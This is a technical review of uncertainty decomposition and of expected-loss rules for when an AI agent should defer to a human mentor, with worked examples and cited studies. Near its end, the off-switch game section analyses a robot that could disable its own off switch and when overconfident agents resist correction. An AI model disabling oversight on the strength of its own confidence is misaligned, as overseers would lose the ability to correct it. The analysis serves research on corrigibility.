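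In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) use the split to choose between the first and third remedies. For each patient, their program lists the diagnoses it can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence, and stops if only one is left. Otherwise, if the epistemic part is at least as large as the aleatoric part, it obtains the correct diagnoses of some similar patients and retrains. If the aleatoric part is larger, it orders another kind of test for the present patient. They tried this on hospital data that included medical records, laboratory tests and microbiological cultures.

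Hoarau and colleagues' program examines the patient again when aleatoric uncertainty is high. This is almost the reverse of the rule that treats high aleatoric uncertainty as a reason not to ask. But the amount of aleatoric uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the next test will help. An agent that sees only $X_1$ has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty regardless of whether the next test would show $X_2$ or an irrelevant third bit. Hoarau and colleagues deal with this by assuming that more expensive tests are also more decisive.

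In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data can reduce. In Young's example, all of the agent's training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin tosses. The agent has to predict a label in a second region, where every label equals the same hidden bit. Someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty about that label, so the agent's uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the usual measure. A single example from the second region would remove this uncertainty, but no amount of further data from the first region will reduce it, so it isn't epistemic if the definition refers to more of the agent's training data.

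Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way data is collected. A defender of the usual definition could say that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, but Young replies that this concedes the point, because the defender must then specify which data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already made a similar concession by defining reducibility in terms of what the modeller can do.

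A new observation can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. In another of Young's examples, a hidden bit $J$ and the outcome $Y$ are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows only whether they differ. Before the agent reads the sensor, it would learn nothing about $Y$ from knowing $J$, so its one bit of uncertainty about $Y$ is all aleatoric. After reading the sensor, it could work out $Y$ from $J$, so the whole bit is epistemic. The agent is still as unsure of $Y$ as before, but a mentor who knows $J$ can now help.

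Some aleatoric uncertainty would remain whatever inputs the agent had. Haußmann and colleagues accept that the split usually depends on the model, but they make an exception for quantum physics. In standard quantum mechanics, no wider model or further measurement would predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so a mentor can't help. The entropy formula gives the same result for this atom as for the exclusive-or of a bit the agent can't see.

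### Starting from the decision instead

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have attached too many different ideas to two words. They propose to start from the decision. Let $z$ be the unknown thing that matters, $p(z)$ the agent's probabilities for it, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$. The agent's uncertainty is then the expected loss of its best action:

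$$h[p]=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

Entropy and variance are special cases of $h$. If the action is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, $h$ is the entropy. If the action is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, $h$ is the variance. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty if they face different decisions.

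The choice of measure matters in practice in the bleeding example, where a wrong discharge has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary admission has a loss of 1. If a patient has a probability $p$ of needing a bed, the uncertainty is the expected loss of the better decision, which is the smaller of $10p$ and $1-p$. For a patient with a 50 per cent chance, the program should admit, and the expected loss is 0.5. For a patient with a 9 per cent chance, it is about 0.9, because discharge and admission are then almost equally bad. The entropy is 1 bit for the first patient and 0.44 for the second, so a program that ranked patients by entropy would put the first above the second, even though the first patient's treatment is easier to decide.

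Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part in the same terms. Suppose the agent has $n$ observations and will collect $m$ more by following some policy $\pi$. The expected reduction in its uncertainty is

$$h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}\,\sim\,\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big],$$

and the part that infinitely many observations would remove is the reducible part. The result depends on the loss, on how the agent learns and on the policy for collecting data. In the exclusive-or example, a policy of collecting more examples with only the first bit reduces nothing, while a policy of looking at the second bit can remove everything. Bickford Smith and colleagues also suggest paying less attention to the infinite limit, since nobody has infinite data, and estimating what a realistic number of new observations would do.

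In this framework, mutual information is an estimate of how much the entropy of the agent's prediction will eventually fall, and it can be a poor one. The agent computes it by averaging over all the parameters it considers plausible, but its future data will come from one actual process. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this by having an agent learn the bias of a simulated coin that was fair.

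After one toss of a fair coin lands heads, an agent that started with the uniform prior used earlier gives heads a probability of two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Its mutual information is 0.20 bits, so it expects its uncertainty to fall by that much in the long run. But because the coin is fair, more tosses will bring the prediction back to one half and raise the entropy to 1 bit. In the simulations, which used up to 1,000 tosses, the error in this estimate shrank as the data accumulated. The estimate was least reliable when the agent had little data, which is when an agent that defers on epistemic uncertainty most needs it.

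Mutual information is still useful for choosing what to learn from. Bickford Smith and colleagues got better models when they picked training examples by mutual information than by total entropy, even though total entropy was often the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They think this is because mutual information is closer to how much the agent will learn about its parameters from the next observation, which matters more when the agent collects only a few examples.

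### How the estimates behave in trained networks

Engineers can't calculate the formula exactly for large networks, so they approximate it. A common method is to train an ensemble of $N$ networks from different random starting points and treat them as $N$ samples of $\theta$. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions, and the epistemic estimate measures how much those predictions disagree.

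Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that a finite ensemble cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one is certain that a picture shows a cat while the other gives "dog" a 1 per cent chance. All the doubt comes from this slight disagreement. Yet the formula gives 0.040 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.005 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so almost nine tenths of the doubt is counted as chance. With two members and two classes, this is the largest epistemic share possible at that level of total uncertainty. For an ensemble of $N$ members, the unattainable combinations all have less than $1/N$ bits of aleatoric uncertainty. The problem therefore shrinks as the ensemble grows, but it affects the confident predictions that large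 networks tend to make.

Christensen and colleagues then trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters, on small photographs and handwritten digits. Both kinds of uncertainty fell as the networks grew, and some of this drop was justified because accuracy improved. The epistemic share of the total also fell, to about 20 per cent in the largest networks. The limit on small ensembles explains part of the fall in share, and adding members to the ensemble raised the share again. If a team moved its agent to a larger network and kept the old threshold for epistemic uncertainty, the agent would therefore call the mentor less often, partly because the ensemble is small.

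Young has a more basic criticism of ensembles. If training leads every member to the same predictions, their disagreement falls to zero even when the true epistemic term is large. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell a thousandfold while the true value stayed the same. If the members instead fit a fixed dataset perfectly, their disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and the engineer sets its scale before training. Agents that ask for advice when several estimates disagree, like the one Da Silva and colleagues built, rely on this kind of signal.

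For language models, the difficulty is questions with several right answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) treated how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia as the true distribution of answers. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gives Elsa 67 per cent and Anna 33 per cent. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of this true distribution, and epistemic uncertainty is the distance from the true distribution to the model's. They built two sets of such questions, MAQA\* with 468 and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and compared them with TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer.

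They tested six versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score below is the probability that a method picks the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty from a pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Entropy of the meanings of repeated answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
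| A small network that reads the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods did worse than guessing. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no method can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart using only the model's prediction. If a model gives two answers equal probability, both may be equally common, in which case the prediction is exactly right, or one of them may be wrong. Ensembles have a similar problem. If each member is certain of a different answer, the mutual information is as high as it can be, but the average prediction is still exactly right if those answers are equally common.

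These results are strong evidence that the methods don't measure what they are named for, but weaker evidence about deferral. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that how often Wikipedia mentions an answer is only a rough substitute for its true probability. Also, a model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name a princess has high epistemic uncertainty by their definition, although it is always right. Somebody who wants the name of any princess loses nothing, so by Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition the model has no uncertainty about the decision and no reason to ask for help.

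Other estimators fail in different cases. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network by calculating how much its prediction would change if its parameters changed slightly. They tested whether this estimate could predict which answers were correct. On TriviaQA, where mutual information did well for Tomov and colleagues, it did about as well as guessing. Their combined estimate did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, but scored only 0.63 there on a similar scale.

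Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, accept that most current methods fail to separate the two. They cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78, and attribute this to calculating both from the same prediction. They instead train a separate output for each, one to predict how much human annotators disagree about a text and the other to predict the model's own errors. The correlation between the two fell to about zero, and the first output did follow the annotators' disagreement.

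Tomov and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because neither output is calculated from the prediction alone. But annotators normally see the same text as the model, so their disagreement can't show what a better-informed mentor would know. The model's errors aren't purely epistemic, since even a perfect model will sometimes be wrong about an ambiguous text.

Mukherjee and colleagues also disagree with the usual proposal for using the estimates. They recommend more evidence or a better model when epistemic uncertainty is high, and abstention or human review when aleatoric uncertainty is high. Keller and colleagues want their robot to call for help when epistemic uncertainty is high and carry on when aleatoric uncertainty is high. Separating the two estimates better wouldn't settle which rule is right, because that depends on what the human knows.

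## The expected-loss rule for deferring

An agent can decide when to defer without classifying its uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. It estimates its average loss from acting and from asking, then chooses the option with the smaller loss. The source of the uncertainty doesn't affect the loss from acting, and it affects the loss from asking only by changing how much the mentor can help.

### Acting with nobody to ask

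Take an agent that has to choose now and can't get help. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of some event, such as a patient needing a hospital bed. The agent doesn't know $\alpha$, but it has a second-order distribution over the possible values, with mean $\bar\alpha$. An action $a$ has a loss of $\ell(a,1)$ if the event happens and $\ell(a,0)$ if it doesn't. If the agent knew $\alpha$, the expected loss of $a$ would be

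$$\alpha\,\ell(a,1)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a,0)=\ell(a,0)+\alpha\,\big[\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)\big].$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so averaging it over the second-order distribution just replaces $\alpha$ with its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,Y)\big]=\ell(a,0)+\bar\alpha\,\big[\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)\big].$$

The expected loss doesn't depend on the spread of the distribution, so two agents with the same mean get the same expected loss for every action and should choose the same one. For example, the two programs for patients with stomach bleeding gave different explanations for the 20 per cent chance that the patient needed a bed, but without a physician to call, both should admit the patient, at an expected loss of 0.8.

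*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) set out this result for risk analysts, using nuclear power plant failures as an example. Howard describes a "definitive" number, which is the probability an analyst would assign to an event if they knew that number. To be consistent, the analyst must use the mean of their distribution for this number, not the median, which some people had suggested. The two can differ greatly. In the invented earthquake region with a single hidden fault, the median was zero, so an owner who used it would pay nothing for protection against a real risk.

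The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard argued that a rational person should be equally willing to bet on a coin before it is tossed and after it has landed but before the result is revealed. The gambler's uncertainty is entirely aleatory before the toss and entirely epistemic afterwards, but the amount is the same. Someone who would pay up to 50 pence before the toss for a ticket worth £1 on heads should also pay up to 50 pence afterwards. Once the coin has landed, the gambler has a reason to ask anyone who saw it, but no reason to bet differently if nobody will tell them.

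If the spread doesn't affect the choice, analysts may be wasting effort when they describe it. Official guidance often tells them to report how uncertain they are about their probabilities. Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008), in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, argue that such descriptions often have no value for the decision and aren't worth producing when someone must take a final action on the information available now.

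The word "final" matters because the panel made an exception for structures whose estimated hazard may change during their lifetime, since a higher estimate can force the owner to strengthen a finished building. Suppose strengthening a plant costs 3 during construction and 10 afterwards, and that two sites have the same mean hazard today, just below the legal limit. Nobody expects to learn more about one site, so its owner can build without strengthening. At the other site, a geological survey has a 40 per cent chance of pushing the estimate over the limit. Building without strengthening there has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the owner should pay 3 now. A lower estimate would save the owner little, so the possible changes don't cancel out. According to the panel, the decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty later knowledge might explain, not on how much is epistemic today.

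The linear argument also applies only to a single decision. When several decisions depend on the same unknown rate, its mean may not be enough, and some decision rules do not average over $\alpha$ at all.

### Comparing the agent with the mentor

Now give the agent a mentor. For a case with inputs $x$, let $L_{\text{act}}(x)$ be the expected loss of the agent's best action, which is also the measure of uncertainty proposed in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Let $L_{\text{men}}(x)$ be the expected loss if the mentor decides, and $c(x)$ the cost of asking, which, as Mozannar and Sontag allow, can differ from case to case. In their formula for the total loss, each case contributes $L_{\text{act}}(x)$ if the agent acts and $L_{\text{men}}(x)+c(x)$ if it defers. The agent can choose separately for each case, so it minimises the total by taking the smaller amount every time. It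 should therefore defer when

$$L_{\text{act}}(x)>L_{\text{men}}(x)+c(x).$$

The agent doesn't need to know what the mentor will say. $L_{\text{men}}(x)$ is an average over everything the mentor might find out and decide, given what the agent can see. For the group of bleeding patients above, suppose a physician would discover who takes blood thinners. On the second team's figures, the physician would admit the quarter who do, with an expected loss of 0.35 × 1 = 0.35, and send the rest home, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The average is

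$$L_{\text{men}}=0.25\times0.35+0.75\times0.5\approx0.46.$$

Adding 0.1 for the interruption gives 0.56. This is less than the 0.8 for acting alone, so the program should call. The team whose model leaves out blood thinners can apply the same rule if it can estimate the physician's loss another way, such as from records of past decisions. Both programs then call, whereas only one did under a rule based on epistemic uncertainty.

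Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the same rule for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one. They count every error as a loss of 1, so the small model should defer when the larger one's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than $c$. Their formula uses the true chances for each input, and they note that the randomness in these is aleatoric, so the best rule contains no epistemic term.

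Many organisations limit the number of referrals instead of setting a cost for each one. A hospital might cap physician review at one patient in ten. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such a limit is equivalent to some fixed cost $c$ per referral. The hospital can raise $c$ until the number of referrals fits the limit, and the program will then refer the patients for whom referral reduces the expected loss the most.

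If the agent acts when it should have asked, or asks when it should have acted, its expected loss rises by the difference between the two sides of the inequality. For the bleeding patients, that difference is about 0.24, so an estimate of the physician's loss could be too high by almost that much without changing the decision. When the two sides are close, a wrong choice adds very little to the expected loss.

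### When the agent's own loss is enough

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence is low. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the classic version, for pattern recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. The system refuses when the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold, which the designer sets from the losses assigned to an error and a refusal.

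No mentor appears in Chow's rule because a refusal always costs the same. Writing this fixed cost as $k$, we have $L_{\text{men}}(x)+c(x)=k$ for every case, and the comparison becomes

$$L_{\text{act}}(x)>k.$$

This is right if the mentor never makes mistakes, because the only loss from deferring then comes from asking. It is also right if the mentor makes mistakes equally often on every kind of case.

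A threshold can work in some other situations. If the mentor's expected loss is always half the agent's, deferring saves half of $L_{\text{act}}(x)$, so the agent should ask when $L_{\text{act}}(x)$ is greater than $2c$. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the agent's own confidence matches the best rule if ranking cases by the agent's chance of error gives the same order as ranking them by how much the mentor would improve on the agent. Anyone who uses a threshold is therefore assuming that the mentor helps most where the agent does worst.

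They tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their small model classified photographs of all kinds of objects, and the larger one specialised in dogs. They trained the larger model on every dog picture in the training set but only some of the others. When it had all the other pictures too, taking its confidence into account made little difference. When it had only 2 or 4 per cent of them, the simple threshold did noticeably worse, because it sent the specialist difficult pictures of things that weren't dogs. (The better rule in this test had to run both models on every picture. A practical agent has to predict the mentor's performance before asking.)

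In another test they gave random labels to all the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. The small model was unsure about these pictures, so the threshold passed them on to the larger model, which was no better at predicting a random label. People who defer only on epistemic uncertainty have this situation in mind, and they are right that the agent shouldn't ask. Comparing expected losses gives the same answer, because the mentor's expected loss is as high as the agent's.

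### What an answer is worth

Instead of handing over the whole decision, the agent can ask for information and then decide for itself. Let $s$ be the mentor's answer. Before asking, the agent knows only how likely each answer is. The value of information is the expected fall in its loss:

$$\text{VoI}=\min_a\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_a\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,Y)\mid s\big]\Big].$$

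The agent should ask when this is greater than $c$. The comparison is the same as before, with the agent's own loss after hearing the answer in place of the mentor's loss. The two losses are equal if the mentor already knows everything the agent knows and makes the best decision by the same measure of loss.

The value of information can't be negative, because the agent is free to ignore the answer. But handing over the decision can have negative value, because the mentor may not know something the agent knows.

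If no possible answer would change the agent's action, the value of information is zero. Let $a^*$ be the best action now, and suppose it would still be best after every answer. The second term is then the average of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*,Y)\mid s]$ over all the answers, which equals $\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*,Y)]$, the first term. For example, the triage program should admit any bleeding patient whose chance of needing a bed is above one in eleven. Suppose a question to the physician could move an estimate of 50 per cent only to 30 or 70 per cent. Either answer would change the estimate, but the program would still admit the patient, so it has no reason to ask.

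The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the same two conditions for paying for a study: the results must be able to change the decision, and the expected gain must exceed the cost. The review also recommends distinguishing clearly between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, but neither condition uses that distinction. The review warns that scientists often judge a study by how much it would reduce the variance of a prediction, which doesn't show whether the reduction matters to any decision.

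Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents that use language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it simulates the possible answers, revises its probabilities and estimates how much its final choice would improve. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the largest remaining improvement. If no question's improvement exceeds its penalty, the model acts.

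One test by Dong and colleagues combined two guessing games. The agent earned 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100, and 10 points for diagnosing the right disease out of 15. A confidence threshold ignores this difference in stakes. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. Across all four kinds of task and various penalties for asking, it equalled or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand for each condition.

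Their agent looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. In the exclusive-or example, the outcome depends on whether two bits differ, so an agent that can see neither bit gains nothing from learning just one of them. It would therefore never start asking, although the two answers together would determine the outcome.

Asking a mentor may be pointless even when the mentor certainly knows something the agent doesn't. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as arranging shared rides or scheduling staff. In each task, a simulated human operator knew several facts that were missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts changed the best plan. Others, which Tang and colleagues call twins, had the same form but left the best plan unchanged. In one task with two vehicles, the requirement that vehicle 1 be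 back by 10:00 changed the best plan, but the requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 did not.

By the usual definitions, the agent's uncertainty about both facts is epistemic, and the operator could remove it with one sentence. Only the question about vehicle 1 is worth asking. The three language models that regularly asked questions had trouble distinguishing those worth asking from those that weren't. Before submitting their first plan, they uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. On a group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the models, asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37 per cent of the relevant facts.

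Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by the worst case instead of an average, but they also find that it depends on what else the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that had only the records. Once the agent knew all the other missing facts, not knowing about the limit could make its plan 14 per cent worse than the best one.

### Two agents and three mentors

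A small example shows where the rules differ. An agent has to predict which of two outcomes will happen, and it loses 10 if it is wrong and 1 if it asks. Agent A knows that each outcome has a probability of 0.5, as with a fair coin. Agent B knows nothing about the probability and has a uniform belief over values from 0 to 1. Either agent loses 5 on average if it predicts without asking.

The table gives the expected loss in each case, including the cost of asking:

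| Option | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 5 | 5 |
| Defer to a mentor who knows no more than the agent | 6 | 6 |
| Defer to a mentor who knows the probability | 6 | 3.5 |
| Defer to a mentor with a cue that is right 90% of the time | 2 | 2 |

A mentor who knows no more than the agent is also wrong half the time, so asking only adds 1 to the expected loss. A mentor who knows the probability can't help A. For B, that mentor picks the likelier outcome and is wrong a quarter of the time on average, as calculated earlier for the unknown coin, so the expected loss is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The cue is evidence about this particular outcome, like a glimpse of a coin that has already landed. A mentor who follows it is wrong one time in ten, whichever agent asks.

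If A and B defer only on epistemic uncertainty, A acts alone and B always asks. If each instead uses the same threshold on its own expected loss, they behave alike. With a threshold of 4, for example, both always ask.

| Agent and mentor | Better choice | Epistemic-only rule | Own loss above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mentor knows no more | Act | Act | Defer (wrong) |
| A, mentor knows the probability | Act | Act | Defer (wrong) |
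| A, mentor has the cue | Defer | Act (wrong) | Defer |
| B, mentor knows no more | Act | Defer (wrong) | Defer (wrong) |
| B, mentor knows the probability | Defer | Defer | Defer |
| B, mentor has the cue | Defer | Defer | Defer |

The epistemic-only rule is right in four of the six cases, and the threshold is right in three. A threshold above 5 would make both agents act every time, which is also right in three cases. Comparing the expected losses gives the right decision in all six, as it must if the agent's figures are correct.

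Counting cases makes the epistemic-only rule look a little better than it is. Its two mistakes add 3 and 1 to the loss, because it misses a very useful cue in case A and asks a mentor who can't help in case B. The threshold of 4 makes three mistakes, but each adds only 1. If all six cases were equally common, asking every time would lead to a lower total loss than deferring only on epistemic uncertainty. With fewer useful cues, the order would be reversed.

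The epistemic-only rule does best when the mentor knows only the probability, but even then it must account for the loss from asking. If asking added a loss of 3 instead of 1, B would lose 5.5 by deferring to this mentor and should act alone.

Either agent should ask a mentor whose cue is right more than 60 per cent of the time, because a mentor who is wrong with probability $e$ gives an expected loss of $10e+1$, which is less than 5 whenever $e$ is below 0.4. A mentor who had already seen the outcome would reduce each agent's expected loss by 5, not counting the loss of 1 for asking. Knowing the probability would reduce B's expected loss by 2.5 and A's by nothing. Howard showed that learning whether an event happens is always worth at least as much as learning its definitive probability.

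### The price of a question

The loss from asking was fixed in the example, but in practice it depends on what else the mentor is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies one person who supervises several agents. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

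In this model, asking incurs one loss for the interruption and another for the time it takes to answer. It may also delay another agent whose question is more urgent. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks the questions by considering each agent separately can always find the best order. They propose estimating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this reduced total loss by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask.

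An agent with other work to do may also do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. Two agents with the same uncertainty may therefore need to ask at different times if only one of them has other work.

The agent should also consider searching for the answer itself, and ask only if asking is better than every alternative. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the information and, if they do, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. This falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two, because each failure makes it less likely that the information is there. The agent may therefore be right to search at first and ask later, even though it still knows nothing about the buyer's requirement.

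### The off-switch game

Sometimes the mentor's side information is about what the mentor wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that works for a human and is unsure whether the human would like its planned action. The robot can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the switch.

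Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, which is negative if the human would rather the robot didn't do it. Switching off has a value of zero. The human knows $U$ and the robot has only probabilities for it. If the human always makes the right choice, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],0\big)\ge 0.$$

This is the value of information again, written with gains instead of losses. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6 because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The gain from waiting is therefore 4. This gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

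Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent can normally replace its uncertainty about its goals with an average without changing its behavior, which is Howard's result applied to preferences. This holds only if the agent can't learn more about its goals, and a human who presses an off switch gives it new evidence about them.

The human in this game may also make mistakes. With the numbers above, a human who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ reduces the value of waiting to $6-10e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a more general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, with slope $\pi'$, and let $C$ be the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Then

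$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The gain from waiting increases with the robot's uncertainty, but only in proportion to the slope, which is how strongly the human's choices respond to the real value of the action. The last term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. One example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler's use of an off switch would have little to do with whether the car was driving well, so the slope is close to zero and the car should keep driving despite some doubts.

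The result also assumes that waiting has no downside. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines this and two other assumptions, that the human is rational and that the game lasts only one round. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is worth 10, and otherwise the action is worth −10, the expected value is 9 for acting and 9.5 for waiting. If using the human's attention reduces the value of waiting by 1, the robot goes ahead, which is correct if the 95 per cent is accurate. If the robot is overconfident, the rule makes it act when it should have waited, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such an agent will be hard to correct.

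In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow each side to know something the other doesn't. They prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the human's information makes the agent's redundant, and that it never needs to defer if its information makes the human's redundant. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the best agent defer less often, although the expected result never gets worse.

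One of their examples is an assistant that wants to run some code to delete files. The code works on either the old version of the user's operating system or the new one. The assistant can see which kind of code it has but not which version the user has, and the user knows only the version. All four combinations are equally likely, and the value of running the code is:

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
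|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

A user who can't see the code should allow it on the new version, where its average value is 2, and refuse it on the old version, where the average is −1. If the assistant has code for the old version, running it immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting for this user's permission is worth −0.5, because the user would block the code when it works and allow it when it doesn't. If the assistant has code for the new version, running it immediately is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 2.5. The assistant should therefore run the old code without asking and wait for permission to run the new code, for an overall average of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always waits. It would do better still, with an average of 2, if it asked which version the user has and then decided for itself.

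The assistant is equally unsure of the user's version in both situations, and the user knows the answer in both. The assistant therefore can't decide when to defer by splitting its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, however it splits it. It has to estimate what the user would do, and an agent that doesn't split its uncertainty still has to estimate what its mentor would do.

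## Estimating what the mentor would add

To compare expected losses, the agent needs to estimate the mentor's expected loss on a case before asking, which it can do from records of past decisions. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients whose nine variables matched those of the bleeding patients above. Physicians admitted the 500 who took blood thinners, of whom 175 did not need a bed, and sent the other 1,500 home, of whom 75 did need one. With a loss of 1 for each unnecessary admission and 10 for each wrong discharge, the physicians' average loss was (175 + 750)/2,000, or about 0.46. This matches the figure calculated earlier from the second team's assumptions about blood thinners. The records need to include only the nine variables, the physicians' decisions and the outcomes, so the agent can calculate the average without knowing who took blood thinners.

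The estimate gets worse with fewer records. Its standard error is about 0.04 with 2,000 patients and 0.19 with 100. Calling the physician was better than acting alone by only 0.24, so a program with 100 records would sometimes make the wrong choice. A program that reads images or text almost never receives the same input twice, so it also has to generalise from similar cases.

### Learning from past decisions

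Training a system to do this is known as learning to defer, and much of the work on it builds on the method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. Each training example has the inputs $x$, the correct answer $y$ and the answer $m$ that the mentor gave at the time. The network has one output for each possible answer, as usual, plus an extra output for deferring. If $p$ stands for these outputs, which add up to 1, the network learns by minimising

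$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The second term counts only when the mentor was right. On those examples the network gets credit for deferring as well as for the correct answer, and on the others only for the correct answer. Let $q(x)$ be the mentor's chance of being right on cases with inputs $x$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become

$$p_y(x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1+q(x)},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}(x)=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}.$$

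The network defers when the extra output is the largest, which happens when the mentor is more likely to be right than the network's best answer. For example, if two answers have chances of 70 and 30 per cent and the mentor is right 90 per cent of the time, the outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the network defers. The reason the mentor does better doesn't affect the decision, because a physician who has more experience and one who can see the patient have the same $q(x)$ if they are right equally often.

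An alternative is to train the agent as usual, train a second model to predict when the mentor is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can go wrong when the agent's model class is limited. In their example, the agent can only separate cases with a straight line, and the mentor is always right about the larger of two groups, partly because of side information. An agent trained alone tries to fit one line to both groups and separates neither properly. If it learns to answer and defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the mentor and fit its line to the smaller one.

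Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, so many teams keep the agent fixed and train only the deferral rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues did this with a small extra model. In one version, they scored each past case +1 if only the mentor was right, −1 if only the agent was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score for cases with the same inputs is the expected reduction in errors from deferring, so the agent should defer when the extra model predicts a score above the smallest reduction that would justify asking.

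The agent's own confidence is an easier trigger to use because it requires no records of the mentor's answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that it often works about as well as more complicated methods. Besides the earlier failures with the dog specialist and the random labels, confidence can fail on cases unlike those the agent trained on. A network's confidence may then no longer match its accuracy, so the agent may not ask even when the mentor would do much better.

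### The density-ratio method

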